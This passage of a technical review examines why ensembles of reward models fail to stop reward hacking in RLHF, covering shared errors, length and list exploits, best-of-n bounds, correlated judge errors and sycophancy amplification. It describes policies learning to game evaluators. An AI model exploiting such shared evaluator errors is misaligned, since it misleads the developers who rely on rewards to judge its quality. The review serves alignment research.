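| Dialogue, 3 billion | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

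The conservative rules beat the mean only in the first row. The differences are small in every row, but a penalty that targeted exploits would be unlikely to lose in five of the six.

Best-of-64 is fairly weak optimization, though. It moves the output at most 3.2 nats from the SFT model, compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so there may have been few exploits for a penalty to prevent. Results with PPO, a harder test, are mixed. In the most heavily hacked dialogue setting above, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. The choice of evaluator may also hide some of the benefit, because the win rate falls if a penalty steers the policy away from an exploit that the XXL evaluator also overrates.

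### Five shared hacks

The researchers then looked for ways the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the SFT model's responses and the preference data. They found five, which they call reward hacks. They used a pretraining ensemble of reward models with 770 million parameters each.

| Task | What changed during PPO | What the preference data looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers containing lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers had lists |
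| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The text shared with the original post doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter | No comparisons |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries kept specific numbers | No comparisons |

The evidence for a shared error is strongest for length. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, all five reward models learned this preference from the same labels, and every policy then favored length much more strongly than the annotators had. The copying may be a result of the added length rather than a separate hack, because a summary that is twice as long and copies at the same rate will share about twice as much text with the post.

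Lists are a less certain example of a shared error. The share of lists reached about 50% for policies trained on the ensemble and on three of its members, but not on the other two. The published curves are for the ensemble mean, which doesn't penalize disagreement. If three members gave a list δ extra points and two gave it none, the mean would rise by 0.6δ, the mean minus one standard deviation by only 0.11δ, and the lowest score not at all. A conservative rule might therefore have stopped the lists. But it might also have failed, because the other two reward models may score lists just as highly, and the policies trained on them may not have learned to exploit this. The paper doesn't report how much the members' scores differed on the hacked responses, except for the one wordy reply that they all rated highly.

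The reward models may have made no errors on the news summaries. They scored whether a summary follows from the article, and a short, vague summary usually does. "A footballer appeared in court" is less likely to be wrong than a sentence that also gives his age and the charge. The reward models could agree because they were all correct, and the fault would then lie in a reward that leaves out informativeness. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because all the reward models led to the same simple strategy of writing less.

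This also makes detection harder, because more examples of factual consistency would only make the reward models more confident that short summaries are consistent.

### Confident extrapolation

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared hacks to extrapolation. They cite earlier work on classifiers, which found that ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two labels are about equally likely, but underestimated it far from the training data. They argue that optimization can push a policy's responses away from the boundary into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

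Suppose five reward models have learned slightly different bonuses for length, from 0.4 to 0.6 points per hundred words. They compare two answers that are equal except that one is a thousand words longer. The longer answer gets 4 to 6 extra points, so every model gives it at least a 98% chance of being preferred, and their probabilities differ by less than two percentage points.

The analogy with classifiers omits the spread in the reward models' scores, but that spread grows too slowly to matter much. The mean bonus is 5 points and the variance is 0.5, so UWO with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.25 points. An ensemble can therefore disagree more about an exploit than about ordinary responses and still rank the exploit first.

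On this account, exploited responses are out-of-distribution, but the reward models in the ensemble still agree on how to score them. Their agreement would therefore not be evidence that a response resembles the training data. A penalty on distance from that data could catch what the ensemble misses. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend work on methods that explicitly represent how far responses have shifted from the preference data. Dai and colleagues, who built BSPO, also warn that all the members of an ensemble may make consistent errors out of distribution.

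However, the Google team did not test this explanation. They measured changes in average length and in the frequency of lists, not how far individual responses were from the training data. The explanation fits the Reddit summaries, which ended up much longer on average than the preferred examples. It fits the lists less well, because about one in twelve training answers had a list. An answer with a list was therefore not unusual in itself, even if a policy that wrote lists half the time was. And extrapolation isn't needed to explain the news summaries if the reward models scored them correctly.

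### Synthetic labels and human labels

Coste and colleagues had reported much better results for ensembles a few months earlier. They found no overoptimization under best-of-n sampling when they used worst-case optimization (WCO) or uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). Eisenstein and colleagues say their own results are more negative and point out that they used human preferences and examined actual reward hacks.

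The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In the synthetic design, the gold model that labels the data also defines true quality, and the only false labels are random. The reward models could still share errors because of their common architecture or gaps in the data, but the labels contain no consistent mistakes for them to learn. Human comparisons do contain such mistakes, and an evaluator like PaLM 2 has at least some chance of exposing them.

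The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Coste and colleagues' ensembles also overoptimized under PPO until they added a small KL penalty, and the Google team also found that ensembles beat single reward models. The studies differ mainly on how much it helps to penalize disagreement within the ensemble. Under PPO with randomly flipped labels, this penalty put UWO 7 or 8 points above the mean, but the Google team gained almost nothing from such a penalty when it used human labels. We would expect this if disagreement picks up random errors and misses systematic ones, though the studies also differ in their models, penalties and tasks.

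### Tests with newer models

Recent studies have repeated parts of the pretraining-seed comparison, but nobody appears to have repeated it in full with current reward models, perhaps because that requires pretraining several large networks from scratch.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used synthetic labels to compare UWO with AdvPO, BSPO and reinforcement learning without any of these penalties. The table shows how often, in percent, a gold model preferred each policy's responses to human-written ones.

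| Task and policy | SFT model | No uncertainty penalty | UWO | AdvPO | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 40.4 |
| Reddit, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 78.3 |
| Reddit, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 50.0 |
| Reddit, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 63.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 31.3 |
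| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 |

UWO did worse than training without a penalty in all four Reddit settings. On AlpacaFarm, UWO only kept the policy at roughly the SFT model's level, whereas training without a penalty made it worse than the SFT model.

This is a harsh test of ensembles, because the researchers used three smaller reward models to keep the total size about the same. It shows that splitting a fixed budget among several reward models can be a poor investment, which is different from showing that their disagreement carries no information. Larger members did not rescue the Pythia 1B result, however. If exploits usually lay far from the data and ensembles were confident about them, methods based on distance or support should beat UWO fairly consistently. AdvPO beat it in four settings out of six and BSPO in three, which is at most weak support for the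 extrapolation account. (The researchers' own method, which reduces the weight of responses whose reward could easily change sign, did best in most settings.)

The best-of-32 test in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measures quality with an exact check instead of a gold model. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, and five automated evaluators from three model families scored them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Ranking the answers by their mean score selected a correct one for 10% of the problems. Ranking by each answer's lowest score or with an uncertainty penalty did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The ensemble beat single evaluators by 2.8 points on average, but even ranking by the lowest score selected a wrong answer for most problems that had a correct one. Only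 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

### Would more varied evaluators help?

Different pretraining seeds add modest variety, since all five T5 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of web text. Language models from different companies differ much more, and developers increasingly use them as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether such judges make different mistakes on a benchmark of response pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges. In pairwise comparisons, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did with one another.

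Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent mistakes on another 3% of the pairs, the judges would be about 92% accurate and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.6. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their estimate for the open-weight judges, but those judges make many more mistakes of their own. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, another 2026 study, found a similar pattern. All nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

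These tests are static, whereas an optimizer actively searches for shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* provides more direct evidence because it reports a training run with four evaluators from different model families. When accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed, the outputs contained formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed despite the wrong answers. Using the lowest score might have helped, since not every evaluator endorsed the reasoning, but the policy had still found a trick that worked across model families. Using different evaluators had not prevented the collapse, but giving them the true answer for just 1% of the training prompts largely prevented it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that an 8-billion-parameter policy could learn tricks that fooled much stronger judges, including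 GPT-4.1.

Strong judges can also agree because they all apply the same incomplete standard, as the T5 models may have done with news summaries. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, to train a policy to answer medical questions. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then compared it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include.

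More hopefully, the same study suggests that disagreement with a stronger outside panel can reveal many exploits of a weak evaluator. When a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, applied the rubrics during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly received credit early on, and 65% later. However, Mahmoud and colleagues define exploitation by the panel's rejection, so they could not count exploits that fooled the panel too.

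The errors that reward models share may change over time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) still lists length and list formatting among the features that preference models overvalue. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrect and penalize it. An ensemble that combined the older model with the overcorrected ones would disagree about long answers regardless of quality, even if its members had seen many long answers in training.

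## What agreement between reward models can and cannot show

A developer who penalizes disagreement between reward models usually also takes agreement as evidence that a score is right. The five hacks that survived a whole ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show that this inference can fail, but not how strong that evidence is in general. Afrin and Shihab work that out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by splitting each reward model's error into a part that all members share and a part unique to that member.

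### Shared and individual error

Suppose J reward models score responses on a common scale. Member j's score for a response is

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the response's true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is member j's individual error. Both errors vary from response to response and average zero over the possible responses to a prompt. For example, c might be +2 for padded answers and −1 for terse ones. An error that raised the score of every response to a prompt equally wouldn't affect which response scores highest, so we can leave it out.

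The ensemble's mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Those errors partly cancel, but c remains in full. To find the disagreement, subtract the mean from each member's score. This leaves u_j − ū, from which both q and c have dropped out. If the individual errors are independent of c and of each other, then

- variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

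Let each member's error have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors. Then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ, and an ensemble of five has these values:

| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The variance and the disagreement add up to 1 in every row. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean.

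### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

A cleverer statistic than the variance wouldn't help. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the members' scores can identify the shared error:

1. Take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero for each prompt.
2. Imagine a second world in which each response's true quality is q + h and the shared error is c − h.
3. Member j's score in that world is (q + h) + (c − h) + u_j, which equals q + c + u_j, the same as before.

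Every statistic of the scores, such as the mean, the minimum or the spread, therefore has the same value in both worlds throughout training, although the shared errors differ by h. For example, five scores of 3 could come from a response of quality 3 scored without error, or from a response of quality 1 that all five models overestimate by 2. One choice of h makes the ensemble's mean exactly right for every response, so scores alone cannot prove that a shared error exists.

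A developer can avoid the proof's conclusion only by assuming something about the errors or bringing in outside information about quality. The argument also covers distance penalties, even though they use a reward model's internal representation instead of its scores. Changing q doesn't change a response's text or how a network represents it, so its latent distance is also the same in both worlds. Treating distant responses as overrated is therefore an assumption about the errors, and testing it requires some measure of true quality.

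### Outside measures of quality

Such a measure, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, can itself be wrong. If a developer uses a separate judge as the anchor and subtracts its score from each member's score to calculate that member's error, the judge's own error enters every result with its sign reversed. There it is indistinguishable from an error the members share. If five members have independent errors with a variance of 1 and the judge's independent error has a variance of 0.5, the members' measured errors have a correlation of 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the subtraction hides the shared error. A gold reward model can therefore make an ensemble look worse or better than it is.

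Two anchors with independent errors solve the first problem. The developer multiplies the errors measured against one anchor by those measured against the other, then averages the products, which cancels the anchors' own errors. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, a single noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

Good anchors are harder to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a response that looks overrated when measured against one anchor could easily look underrated against the other.

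Exact checks avoid this difficulty where they exist, and the 1% of true answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* suggests that a few may be enough.

### How much a search can exploit

In best-of-n sampling, the selected response's overstatement is its mean score minus its true quality. This can't be larger than the largest error among the n candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement is at most

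√(2v · ln n)

where v is the variance of the mean's error. With 64 candidates, five members with a correlation of 0.8 have a bound of about 2.6, compared with 1.3 for five members with independent errors and 2.9 for a single reward model. (The unit is the standard deviation of one member's error.) An unlimited number of members with a correlation of 0.8 would still have a bound of about 2.6.

The number of candidates matters less than the correlation between members. With independent members, the bound is 1.9 at n = 12,500, the most candidates that Coste and colleagues used. This is lower than the bound for the correlated members at n = 64.

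These figures are upper limits. If true quality also follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the expected overstatement at n = 64 is about 1.5 for the correlated ensemble and 0.4 for the independent one. About 95% of that 1.5 is shared error, because shared error accounts for 0.80 of the 0.84 variance in the ensemble mean's error. The shared error in the winning response is slightly larger than it would be with a single reward model, 1.38 against 1.33, because averaging removes much of the individual error and so gives shared error more influence on which response wins. The members of such an ensemble would therefore tend to agree about the responses they overrate, even though the total overstatement has fallen.

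Afrin and Shihab's main check on real evaluators was the best-of-32 test on grade-school mathematics, in which five evaluators chose among a small model's answers. They compared six ways of choosing an answer on 120 test problems, after tuning the methods on other problems.

| Selection rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared influences on the evaluators | 11 |
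| Plain mean | 12 |
| Weights chosen to minimize the variance of the mean's error | 13 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

Weighting the evaluators or modelling the influences they share didn't clearly beat the plain mean either. Averaging reduced overstatement more than it improved selection, as we would expect if the evaluators shared much of the remaining error. On a scale where a correct answer counts as 1, overstatement was 0.107 lower with all five evaluators than with a single evaluator on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), while the share of correct selections rose by only 0.028.

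However, the test covered only one task and one 360-million-parameter model, and three of its five evaluators were versions of the same DeBERTa reward model. Most of its problems also had no correct answer for any rule to select.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a bound that developers could calculate from data without assuming normal-like tails. With 80 problems for calibration, the bound was no tighter than the range of possible scores in any of the 855 cases they tried, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of responses. They add that their guarantees don't cover unrestricted policy training, which can move toward responses where the assumptions about the errors no longer hold. The theory therefore doesn't cover PPO, where ensembles have had the most trouble.

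### Agreement about a single response

The formulas above describe averages over many responses, but UWO depends on disagreement to distinguish one response from another. Independent errors are not enough for this. If all the errors are normally distributed with the same variances for every response, the disagreement about a response is statistically independent of the mean's error on it, because the average and variance of a normal sample are independent. Close agreement is then no evidence that the mean is right, even if the members share no errors.

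Disagreement between reward models becomes informative when some responses are harder to score than others. If the training data contain few comparisons about legal citations, for example, the models' individual errors on citations will be large, and so will the error of their mean score. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, studied it with summaries of Reddit posts. They built every ensemble from one pretrained language model, giving each member a different initial scoring layer and a different random half of the comparisons. So that they would know the right answers, they trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human comparisons and had it label the ensemble's training data. For each test pair, they then compared two numbers:

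- the variance among the members' predicted probabilities that one summary was better
- the gap between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate experiment with human labels, the researchers used an ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons for training. Selecting the pairs with the most disagreement worked no better than selecting at random. Yet the predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated overall, so an ensemble can give a roughly accurate overall error rate even when its disagreement doesn't identify which comparisons it gets wrong.

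Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model. The experiment may also make the ensemble look better than it is, because any mistake it shared with the oracle counted as correct. However, the test summaries were ordinary, and nobody had optimized them against the ensemble. Exploited responses might cause more disagreement, as the argument from ensembles implies.

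Agreement between models is evidence that they are right on ordinary test items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed, and on 63.1% of the rest. Agreement between independent judges would be much stronger evidence.

The majority was right on 720 of the 1,000 items, including 290 unanimous ones, and wrong on 280, including 29 unanimous ones. Unanimity was therefore about four times as common among right verdicts as among wrong ones, so knowing that a verdict was unanimous raised the probability that it was right from 72% to 91%. If only 10% of the majority's verdicts had been right, the same fourfold ratio would have raised that probability to just 30%.

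Optimization can lower both numbers in this calculation. Overoptimization reduces the share of high-scoring responses that are good. Selecting for a high mean score also favors bad responses that all the members overrate, so unanimity becomes more common among them and the factor of four shrinks. A developer who measures the reliability of agreement on ordinary responses will therefore probably overestimate it for optimized ones.

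### Errors shared across model families

If reward models built from one pretrained model are too alike, an ensemble can instead combine models from different developers. This helps less if those models make many of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analyzed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. If that pattern holds for reward models, replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate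 ones could reduce each member's errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by learning to make the same mistakes.

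Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above about 2.6. The correlation was only slightly higher within model families than between them, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number to 1.94. On pairs of chatbot responses, a task closer to a reward model's, the effective number was 1.99, and the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

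Shared difficulty explains little of this correlation. Items that are hard for every judge produce some correlation even when the judges err independently, but when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Doubtful answer keys could also create false correlation, just as a noisy anchor does. But Kohli had 100 human labels for each item, and even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

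That objection applies more strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is close to the 0.8 in the example above, and the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But when forecasts are scored against what happened, every forecaster's error includes the same luck. If three forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical, although none of them misjudged anything. The correlation between the models' misjudgments could therefore be well below 0.77.

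The errors of actual reward models also look highly correlated. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The test used a fifth reward model as the anchor, and that model's own errors would inflate the correlation, so 1.5 may be too low. None of these studies measured how closely errors agree on responses from a policy trained against the ensemble, which is the correlation that matters most for overoptimization.

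### When averaging converges on the right answer

The theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* , by which averaging unbiased reward models leads toward the best attainable gold score, seems to point the other way. Its proof has two parts:

1. If two reward functions are close on the starting model's responses, the policies optimal for each of them earn similar gold rewards. The difference is at most a constant times the root-mean-square gap between the two functions.
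2. The average of k independent, unbiased reward models has a mean squared gap of σ²/k from the gold reward, where σ² is the mean squared gap for one member. The root-mean-square gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

A shared bias adds its mean square to the mean squared gap in the second part. Afrin and Shihab make the same split, where the shared error c corresponds to the bias. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The convergence result holds when c is zero, while the dispute over agreement is about how large c is.

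Even without bias, the guarantee can be very loose. The constant in the first part can be as large as e^(2B/τ)/τ, where τ is the KL coefficient and B is the largest absolute reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, that is about 7 when τ = 1 but nearly 5 billion when τ = 0.1. The actual constant may be far smaller, but with a weak KL penalty the theorem guarantees little about an ensemble of five. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

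"Unbiased" is also a strong condition. It means that a member's scores, averaged over all the training runs that could have produced it, equal the gold reward up to a constant for each prompt. If the runs differ only in their random seeds, anything they share can bias that average, including the base model (the pretrained network they all start from), the comparisons and the annotators' habits. Fine-tuning more members from the same base model therefore gives a more precise estimate of what that base model tends to produce, which isn't necessarily the gold reward. The paper makes this point and connects it to the shared hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

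Reward models keep some of their base model's biases even after training on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama favored "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The new study found a more general pattern, in which Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher.

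Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to these words. When they trained their own reward models from both base models, with the same data and settings, the difference reappeared and persisted as they added preference data. *RewardUQ*, which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, likewise finds that model size and initialization affect the results more than anything else it varied.

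The example shows how the theorem's premise fails, although a preference for "Love" over "Freedom" isn't an exploit and one-word answers are far from ordinary responses. Two groups of reward models trained on the same comparisons rank the answers differently, so at least one group must be biased relative to the ranking the annotators would give. Five Gemma-based models could all score "Love" higher and show no sign of a problem. Replacing two of them with Llama-based models would make the same bias appear as disagreement.

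Suppose each member's error variance of 1 consists of 0.4 that all base models share, 0.4 that is specific to the base model and 0.2 that is specific to the training run. By the earlier formulas, if five members are fine-tuned from one base model, their mean has an error variance of 0.84 and their expected disagreement is 0.16. If each member comes from a different base model, the error variance of the mean falls to 0.52 and the expected disagreement rises to 0.48. Disagreement triples even though each member is as accurate as before. The 0.4 that all base models share, perhaps because they learned from the same annotators, remains in the mean's error and still cannot be detected from the members' scores.

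## Whether exploits lie near the training data or far from it

A response that every reward model overrates could be an ordinary answer or something no annotator has ever seen. The difference matters because Gao and colleagues thought gold scores fell mainly because of extremal Goodhart, in which exploits lie outside the range of the training data. BSPO's comparison of supported and unsupported responses provides some evidence for that view. The simplest argument against it is that best-of-n sampling can overoptimize even though it returns only what the starting model already writes.

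### What best-of-n can reach

Every candidate in best-of-n comes from the reference model, usually the SFT model, so a response's chance of winning is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. With n = 12,500, a kind of response that the model writes once in a million tries can win at most 1.25% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version of this. Let U be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by n · U^(n−1). The top-scoring response gets the full factor of n, while the factor for a median response is practically zero. The KL formula for best-of-n follows, because the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. Since log U averages −1/n over the winners,

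KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 12,500 this is 9.43 − 1.00, which gives the 8.4 nats in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how selection can go wrong within these limits. A model has three possible responses. Two have a probability of 49% each, true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of only 0.4, but a spurious feature lifts its score to 0.64. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives a familiar curve:

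| n | Chance that the third response wins | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.403 |

Across the three responses, the score keeps rising while quality peaks and then collapses. The model could have written all three without any optimization, so overoptimization doesn't require responses outside the reference model's support.

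That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so almost nothing lies outside its support. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also has the same support as the starting model. The n-fold limit is more useful, because it makes best-of-n very unlikely to produce text that the reference model would practically never write.

### Rare responses and thin coverage

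A response can be one that the reference model is able to produce and still be almost absent from the preference data. In best-of-n sampling with n = 12,500, half of the winners score in the top 1 in 18,000 of the model's responses. Coste and colleagues' preference data contained about 92,000 responses, so a kind of response that the policy writes once in 12,500 tries would appear about seven times. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, about two of those seven comparisons would favor the wrong response. If a different model wrote the preference data, it may contain no examples.

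Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put this reply into mathematical form. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. Because best-of-n multiplies no probability by more than n, the root-mean-square error on the winners can be as large as ε√n. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

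C/n + ε√n

once n is large enough. C is the coverage coefficient, which is large if the comparison policy's responses are rare in the reference model. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a longer search is more likely to find a good response. The second grows, because a longer search is also more likely to find an overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow like ε√n, and the responses that cause it have a small probability under the reference model.

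For example, suppose a reward model is perfect except on one response in 10,000, which it overrates by one point, enough to outscore every other response. Then ε is 0.01, and a test on 2,000 ordinary responses would probably miss the flaw. Best-of-64 returns the overrated response 0.6% of the time, but best-of-12,500 returns it 71% of the time.

The researchers also tested best-of-n on grade-school mathematics, where they could check the answers exactly. They drew 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and selected among them with each of four reward models. The smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with an unselected answer, while the other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. All four searches used the same n and so had the same limit on their distance from the reference model, which means that distance can't explain why only one of them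 lowered accuracy.

A selection method that limits how much any rare response can gain turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. This is consistent with rare responses having caused the loss, though the researchers reported the best of several settings. So exploits can be near the reference model, as the best-of-n argument shows, but may still be in a region that the preference data barely cover.

### Biases on ordinary pairs

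Responses that nobody has optimized provide better evidence for exploits near the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model rewrote ordinary answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. People and reward models then compared the two versions. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

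The researchers traced some of these biases to the labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models amplified slight preferences like this. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The figures for formatting are weaker evidence of error, though they look even more dramatic. Annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one had structure, while reward models chose it in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. But people who judged the rewritten pairs liked structure about as much as the reward models did. Training pairs differ in many ways besides formatting, which probably hides some of the annotators' preference for structure. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024)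 also found format biases in people, GPT-4 and open preference models. A reward model that favors lists may be predicting annotators' choices correctly, even if a policy that wrote only lists would annoy them.

Adding targeted comparisons helped most where the errors were clearest. The researchers added more of a feature, such as vagueness or jargon, to rejected responses and trained the reward models to prefer the originally chosen ones. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. This suggests that the original data didn't separate these features from quality, so more data of the same kind might only have reinforced the mistake.

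*One Bias After Another* measured similar errors on questions with known answers, so the errors can't be differences in taste. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, five reward models became 22.6% less accurate, on average, at choosing it over a wrong one. Another test used questions that the reward models got right on their own. When a user suggested a wrong answer to one of these questions, the models favored that answer 24 to 63% of the time. Unfamiliarity with the questions can't explain these errors.

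All five reward models showed both biases, although they came from three developers and used several base models. An ensemble of them would probably overrate many of the same confident or agreeable answers. Short answers with or without a hedge are also not unusual, though the researchers did not measure how far these answers were from the training data.

These tests show which errors a policy could exploit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed test set can't show which ones it will exploit, even with access to true quality. In their proof, the same reward model with the same bias correction helps with one reference model and does harm with another, while every test score stays the same. Evidence of which errors get exploited therefore has to come from the policies themselves.

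### How far optimization pushes a bias

A policy can exploit a bias heavily using only responses it was already likely to give. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the KL-penalized objective, a behavior becomes more common exactly when responses with that behavior have a higher average e^(r/τ) than the rest, where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 points higher than correction. With τ = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about 148-fold, so the model agrees 97% of the time. It could easily have given any of these responses before. If it had originally agreed only once in 10,000 times, the same bias would have raised the rate to 1.5%.

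In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the policy's behavior in every configuration. Eisenstein and colleagues observed lists rise from about 8% of answers in the data to about 50% of the policy's answers. A feature that is either present or absent, such as a list, can't take a value outside its range in the data, but its frequency can change.

Response length can move outside the range seen in training, and it sometimes grows a lot. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports length increases of 15%, 22% and 64% on three datasets under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) cites an analysis in which DPO policies wrote responses almost twice as long as the labelled ones. *Disentangling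 Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) links length exploitation under DPO to out-of-distribution responses.

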